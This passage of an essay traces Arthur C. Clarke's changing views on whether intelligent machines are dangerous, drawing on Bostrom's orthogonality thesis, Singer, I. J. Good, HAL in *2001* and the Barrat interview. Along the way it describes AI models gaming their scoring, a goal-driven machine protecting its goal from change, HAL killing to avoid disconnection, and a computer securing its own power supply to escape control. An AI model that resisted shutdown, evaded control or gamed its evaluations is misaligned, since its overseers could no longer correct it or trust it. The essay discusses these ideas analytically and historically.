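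The companies have since replaced the models in these experiments with much more capable ones, so the percentages may not hold today. But the results still refute the idea that more reasoning always brings more cooperation.

Results from these games are weak evidence about a model's character, whether the model cooperates or defects. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, and a model that defects may be giving the textbook answer to what it takes for an exercise. The points are worth nothing to it and the other player may not exist, so a model that would never cheat a real person might still defect. A model trained to be agreeable might also cooperate in the game but behave quite differently when it has a real task to finish, as the models that had learned to game their scoring did.

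The games also leave out most of what makes a powerful machine worrying. The players usually have equal power and two or three permitted moves, and none of them can deceive the experimenter, rewrite the rules or stop the other player from playing. It would be better evidence to see how a model behaves when it can do such things and expects to get away with them. The evidence from the students is limited in the same way, since they played for small sums under supervision.

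### Can any goal go with high intelligence?

Clarke's claim might still be true of minds far beyond these models if very high intelligence changed what a being wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that it need not. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom saw nothing paradoxical in a superintelligence whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach, calculate the decimals of pi or make as many paperclips as possible.

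Bostrom, much like Pinker, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Having more of that skill gives an agent no reason to change its ends. A paperclip-making AI would cooperate with people for as long as that produced more paperclips. In the game, it would treat a partner very well if the partner was strong enough to punish it and very badly if the partner was helpless, all without changing its goal.

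Bostrom's thesis is about which goals are possible, so it doesn't imply that machines will probably have goals like these. He thought people could partly predict a machine's motives from its designers' intentions, or from a human mind if engineers had copied one to make the machine. The thesis contradicts Clarke's claim only if Clarke meant it to hold without exception. Clarke could still be right that the machines people build will tend to be cooperative, but he would need a reason based on how people build them.

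The best reply comes from philosophers who think that reason leads towards moral truth. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because someone who starts may end up somewhere they never meant to go. People probably evolved the ability to reason because it helped them survive. But someone who has to justify their conduct to others can't just say "because it benefits me", and once they look for reasons that others could accept, they may notice that, from an impartial point of view, their own interests matter no more than anyone else's. Singer thought this helped explain why people had extended moral concern from their tribe to their nation, then to all humanity and eventually to animals. A superintelligence would take this reasoning further than any human, and might conclude that spending its existence counting grains of sand is pointless.

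Bostrom anticipated this kind of reply. He considered the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom answered that even if he was irrational, the man could still be very good at planning and prediction, the abilities that would make a machine powerful.

Müller and Cannon (2022) objected to this argument in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, saying that the case for AI risk needs two kinds of intelligence. A machine that escapes human control would need human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. But in their view, the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for the narrower skill of finding means to a goal. They asked, in effect, why a machine that can think about everything else couldn't also think about whether its goal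 is worth having.

The machine could probably think about its goal, but Bostrom argued that it would keep it. An agent that wants paperclips can foresee that it will make fewer of them if it stops wanting them, so it has a reason to protect its goal from change. Singer's escalator argument would apply to such a machine only if recognizing a moral truth were enough to motivate it, whatever it already wanted. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether this is true even of humans, many of whom accept that they ought to give more to the poor but don't.

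If Singer is right and a superintelligence would act on impartial morality, it would not want to exploit people. But like Clarke, it might not put their survival first.

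## Was Clarke an optimist? Later statements and later citations

Whether Clarke was an optimist about machines depends on the question. In 1962 he thought that machines would not be hostile, that humans would not stay in charge, and that being replaced would not be bad. Most people would find his views on hostility and replacement optimistic and his view on control very pessimistic. Clarke could sound cheerful about all three because he didn't think it mattered much who was in charge.

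Other writers have combined the answers differently. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, 2012) contains a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. It starts in 1863 with Samuel Butler, who agreed with Clarke that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". Butler, perhaps half joking, thought this was so bad that people should immediately declare war to the death on machines and destroy every one of them, which fits Clarke's guess that humans would start any such war. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), the machines aren't malevolent, but in serving people and guarding them from harm, they interfere in every part of life and lobotomize anyone who resists.

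Clarke did not call himself an optimist in the book. According to the introduction, in the text Arsov reproduces, unlimited optimism and unlimited pessimism about the future are "equally justified", depending on one's point of view. In the last chapter, Clarke admits to swinging between pride in human achievement and the conviction that humanity will pass away "leaving little mark on the universe".

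### The broadcast and the stories

In September 1964 Clarke appeared in an early episode of the BBC science series *Horizon*. According to Dangerous Minds' *Predictions about the year 2000 by Arthur C. Clarke from 1964*, the episode was called "The Knowledge Explosion", and Clarke had started work with Stanley Kubrick that May on what became *2001: A Space Odyssey*. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, transcribed the passage about machines. Clarke said that computers were still "complete morons" but would start to think within another generation, and would eventually "completely outthink their makers". He saw no reason to find this depressing, saying that humans had superseded the Neanderthals and the Cro-Magnons and should think it a privilege to be "stepping stones to higher things".

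This passage repeats the 1962 forecast, including the Neanderthals, in a slightly warmer tone. Clarke does not say in it whether the machines will be friendly. He adds the Cro-Magnons, who can count as stepping stones because they were early members of our own species, but machines would share none of our genes.

Clarke's fiction from those years is darker. In the short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", satellites join the world's telephone exchanges into a network so large that it becomes a mind. The engineers who work this out expect it to behave like a newborn baby. Accidents soon happen around the world, though the network has no grudge against anyone. By the time the engineers think of disconnecting the satellites, it is too late, and the last line implies that humanity is finished.

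HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001* (1968), is a harder case. Its designers built it to report the truth, but its orders require it to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts who are awake, Frank Poole and David Bowman. Under the strain of this conflict, HAL begins to make mistakes. When the astronauts consider disconnecting it, HAL kills Poole and tries to kill Bowman. Smithsonian magazine's *Inching Closer to Clarke's Prediction* attributes to the novel's HAL guilt and remorse over the concealment, terror at being disconnected, and "vindictiveness" in the killing. If that reading is right, HAL becomes malevolent, or nearly so, without inheriting anything from the jungle.

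The story fits Clarke's 1962 remark that humans would be the ones to start a war with machines, since HAL would have been harmless if its superiors had not told it to lie. But HAL still kills Poole, and it would be odd to conclude from the novel that people have "certainly nothing to fear" from intelligent machines, even if every disaster begins with a human mistake.

Neither story is good evidence of what Clarke expected to happen. In a 1995 interview published by Mesirow (2013) in *Science Fiction and Prophecy*, Clarke said that science fiction is about "what if?" rather than prediction, and that a nasty future is easier and more exciting to write about than a peaceful one. The stories show only that he could imagine intelligent machines doing terrible harm, usually for a reason other than hatred of mankind.

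### "The Mind of the Machine"

Clarke's essay in the December 1968 issue of Playboy is better evidence because it is a forecast, and Clarke is much more worried in it than in the 1962 chapter. He discusses the British mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine, which would surpass humans at every intellectual task. Clarke expected that once machines reached the human level, they would improve themselves in "a kind of chain reaction", with each generation of computers lasting perhaps a few months. Good had compared building such a machine to playing with fire, which once helped humans keep the other animals at bay. In reply, Clarke warned that humans might now be the "other animals", adding "look what's happened to them".

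He also quotes Good's remark that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make. Good's best-known version, from 1965, includes the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Clarke leaves this condition out, much as he had left out Wiener's warning in 1962, although he may have been quoting a different article by Good. lukeprog quotes Good as saying in 1959 that the result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race". By 1970 Good was arguing that being ready to cut off the power would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed and later imprisoned.

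Clarke does discuss control elsewhere in the essay. He quotes Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, on whether people could keep some control over the machines, "assuming that we would want to", and calls that phrase "ominous". He urges people to think about what human beings are for "while we still have some control over the rules", because in a few more years it will be "much too late". The 1962 chapter contains nothing like this and treats the takeover as something to accept gracefully. By 1968 Clarke thought that what people did beforehand could affect the outcome.

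In the strangest part of the essay, Clarke asks how many people a world run by machines ought to contain. He notes that one possible answer is zero, but his own guess is about a million. If the machines saw any more than that as an epidemic, he writes, they might order euthanasia for everyone with an IQ below 150, but he hopes that "such drastic measures will not be necessary". On the usual scale, about one person in 2,300 scores that high, so the order would have spared roughly one and a half million of the three and a half billion people then alive. Clarke is joking, at least partly. But six years after saying that there was nothing to fear, he was describing machines that kill almost everyone without malice.

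Clarke's serious forecast is more pleasant. Humans become a rare and mostly nomadic species on a planet that has largely returned to wilderness, while the machines pursue their own culture in the deep sea or in orbit. There are "no areas of conflict", and Clarke sees no reason why the arrangement should not last "at least for many centuries". He compares it to the Amish of Pennsylvania, who prosper inside a larger society whose values they have mostly rejected. But the Amish live among people of their own species, under laws that protect them, and they prosper because their neighbours are willing to leave them alone. The comparison assumes that machines would be equally willing, which is what Clarke needed to show.

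Clarke doesn't expect the arrangement to last. The machines will eventually take up goals that people cannot understand, and they may then leave for the stars, making humans the reluctant masters of the Solar System again. He takes the other possibility from a story by Fredric Brown, in which someone asks a supercomputer whether there is a God. The computer makes sure that nobody can cut off its power, then answers, "Now there is." This is what Russell's reasoning about the coffee robot would lead us to expect, and it is a plain case of loss of control. Clarke calls the story "an echo from the future" and draws the hopeful moral that perhaps the human role was to create God, after which "it will be time to play".

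In 1968, as in 1962, Clarke expected no war with machines, thought humans would lose their place to them, and did not consider this a tragedy. But he had become less sure that the change would go well. He wrote that unless the whole human race reached the educational level of the average college graduate within fifty years, it would not have "a sporting chance of seeing the year 2200".

### From 1970 to the Barrat interview

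Clarke's confidence varied a good deal after 1962. In a Caltech magazine around 1970, he predicted that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001, and said that when they did, "all bets are off". If he meant it, he was no longer sure that people had nothing to fear. Yet in the same article he looked forward to home computers that would mind the children and do the tax returns.

In 1995 Clarke was still certain that machine intelligence would come. He told Mesirow that people who denied it "merely prove that some biological systems don't have much intelligence". But he was less sure that intelligence was worth having. Cockroaches had lasted a hundred million years, he said, and he wondered, laughing, whether intelligence might doom its possessors, as armour may have doomed some dinosaurs. He also thought that contact with a civilization thousands of years ahead of ours might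 leave people depressed or even suicidal, because they would see no point in going on. In 1968 he had said that the superior knowledge of machines need not give anyone an inferiority complex, since a visit to the New York Public Library could already do that. His 1995 remark was about aliens, but there is no obvious reason why people would react better to superior machines.

Clarke still kept the dismissal in the 1999 edition of *Profiles of the Future*. In a postscript he added to the chapter, he dated the original to "6 BH (Before HAL)" and wrote that many of its ideas are "now taken for granted". He also conceded that a computer like HAL had proved far harder to build than enthusiasts had imagined.

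The main evidence that Clarke changed his mind comes from 2000, when the documentary maker James Barrat interviewed him in Sri Lanka for a television film about *2001*. Barrat also spoke to the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who were both optimistic about sharing the planet with intelligent machines. Clarke was pessimistic, and his view helped inspire Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), a warning about advanced AI.

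Barrat has given several versions of what Clarke said. In Barrat's account of the book's origins, which a blog reposted as *Our Final Invention* (2016), Clarke says that it is "just a matter of time before machines dominate mankind" and adds, "Intelligence will win out." The biography on Macmillan Speakers, which promotes Barrat's lectures, also includes the remark about intelligence, but follows it with "We'll lose the race with intelligent machines." Interviewed for Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, Barrat paraphrased Clarke, saying that Clarke expected humans to compete with the machines for survival and lose but "wasn't specific" about what would happen.

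*A conversation with James Barrat*, from 2017, gives another version, in which Clarke "said something like this": humans steer the future because they are the smartest creatures, so smarter machines will steer it instead. But Barrat had presented that thought as his own in the Smithsonian magazine interview, and Macmillan Speakers' *James Barrat* also credits it to him. He may have come to remember his own idea as Clarke's.

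Clarke probably did say that intelligence would win out, since two of these accounts quote it and a third paraphrases it. The remarks about domination and about losing the race could both come from one longer answer. In every version the machines prevail, but Clarke had been saying so for almost forty years. It was other people who called this "pessimistic" and "gloomy". An interviewer who had just listened to Kurzweil could easily take as gloom what Clarke regarded as the next stage of evolution.

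The struggle for survival would be the only new element. It doesn't fit the peaceful coexistence of 1968, and it fits even less well with the claim that intelligence brings cooperation. But it appears in a paraphrase from more than a decade after the interview, and in none of the direct quotations. Barrat filmed the interview, so the footage, if it survives, would be much better evidence than any of his retellings.

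Judging by the available evidence, Clarke changed his tone more than his position. His view on control stayed the same, and he reprinted his view of hostility a year before he met Barrat. His view of whether replacement would be bad is the most likely to have changed, since he accepted the prospect serenely in 1962 but was giving warnings by 1968. He had also grown less hopeful about people. When *A rendezvous with the master* (The Japan Times, 2002) asked whether the impulses behind the devastation of the twentieth century were fading, Clarke, then 84, replied that he did not see "many hopeful signs of improvement". He was talking about human violence, so his answer doesn't settle what he thought of machines.

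### Who cites the passage

Clear examples of anyone using the 1962 dismissal in the debate about AI risk are hard to find, though it is very quotable. One is Improve the News' *Arthur Clarke*, a page on a news site that collects public figures' statements on controversial questions. Under "Does AI Pose an Existential Threat to Humanity?", the page lists only one sentence from Clarke, which says that people who picture machines as active enemies are "merely projecting their own aggressive instincts".

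Clarke's sentence is about the motives of machines, while the site's question is about whether humanity survives. A reader would naturally take the sentence as a "no", but Clarke writes in the same chapter that machines may one day think humankind off the face of the Earth, which sounds more like a "yes".

Improve the News also files the sentence under "Will AI Bring Economic Risks?", where it fits even less well. Clarke's view on that subject was not reassuring. In Playboy in 1968, he predicted that before the late 21st century the talents of even superior people would be as hard to sell as their muscle power, and that the main problem of the future would be designing societies for "full unemployment".

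Sceptics can now take the projection argument from Pinker, a better-known source, as Shermer (2017) did when arguing against AI doomsday scenarios. Clarke is also missing from the references in Muehlhauser's timeline, but this is little evidence about his influence. The timeline is incomplete by its own description, stops at 1993, and collects new arguments that AI could be catastrophic. Clarke's dismissal of one such fear was outside its scope, and the warnings in the 1968 essay came largely from Good.

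The 1964 broadcast has since drawn more comment. O'Toole reports that some people now find Clarke's statements in it threatening. Others enjoy them. Open Culture's *Sci-Fi Writer Arthur C. Clarke Predicts the Future in 1964* (2026) offers the clip to readers who want to remember feeling certain that the coming decades would be full of wonder. Both reactions make sense, because Clarke predicted the end of human supremacy and was delighted about it.

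People on both sides of the argument have thus used Clarke's words, and they agree on more than one might expect. Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that humans have "a biological basis for aggression that machines lack". He therefore accepts the premise of Clarke's projection argument, but he still believes that everyone on the planet has much to fear because, like Russell, he worries about instrumental convergence.

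### Clarke's own rule about dismissals

*Profiles of the Future* opens with two chapters on experts who declared things impossible shortly before they happened. Clarke sorts the mistakes into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the relevant facts but cannot see what follows from them. The astronomer Simon Newcomb published a proof that no practical machine could carry a man through the air at about the time the Wright brothers were putting an engine on wings. In a failure of imagination, the vital facts have not been discovered and the forecaster doesn't admit that they might exist. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn the chemical make-up of the stars, but astronomers later did so with the spectroscope.

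Clarke drew what is now called his First Law from such cases. It states that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and "very probably wrong" when he says that it is impossible. Clarke defined "elderly" in physics and mathematics as over thirty. He had a degree in both and was 44 in 1962, so he met his own definition.

Taken literally, Clarke's dismissal is on the safe side of this law, since he claims only that a friendly machine is possible. But "certainly nothing to fear" rules out a danger, and the law is a warning against ruling things out. This looks partly like a failure of nerve, because Clarke already knew from Wiener that machines might escape human control. It was also a failure of imagination, since he did not allow for machines becoming aggressive in some way he hadn't thought of, such as through training on human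 writing. He says that nobody can blame Comte for not imagining the spectroscope, and it would be just as unfair to blame Clarke for not imagining language models, but he was wrong to say "certainly".

By Clarke's own standards, calling the fear absurd was not an argument against it either. In the first chapter he writes that calling an idea fantastic is no objection to a project. In the 1964 broadcast, quoted in Open Culture's *In 1964, Arthur C. Clarke Predicts the Internet, 3D Printers* (2014), he said that if a prophet described the future exactly, the predictions would sound "so absurd, so far-fetched" that everyone would laugh.

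Still, the law can't show that the people Clarke laughed at were right. He chose his examples from dismissals that failed, but many others, such as those of perpetual motion, held up. The law is a reason to examine the argument for a danger before laughing at it, as Clarke's story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford illustrates. Rutherford knew more about the atom than anyone alive, and he often made fun of people who thought its energy could be released. He died in 1937, five years before the first chain reaction.

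Clarke says at the end of the second chapter that he expects to make such mistakes himself. In the 1999 edition he admitted "occasional Failures of Imagination" in his chapter on communications satellites, where he had not foreseen the fax machine and the personal computer.
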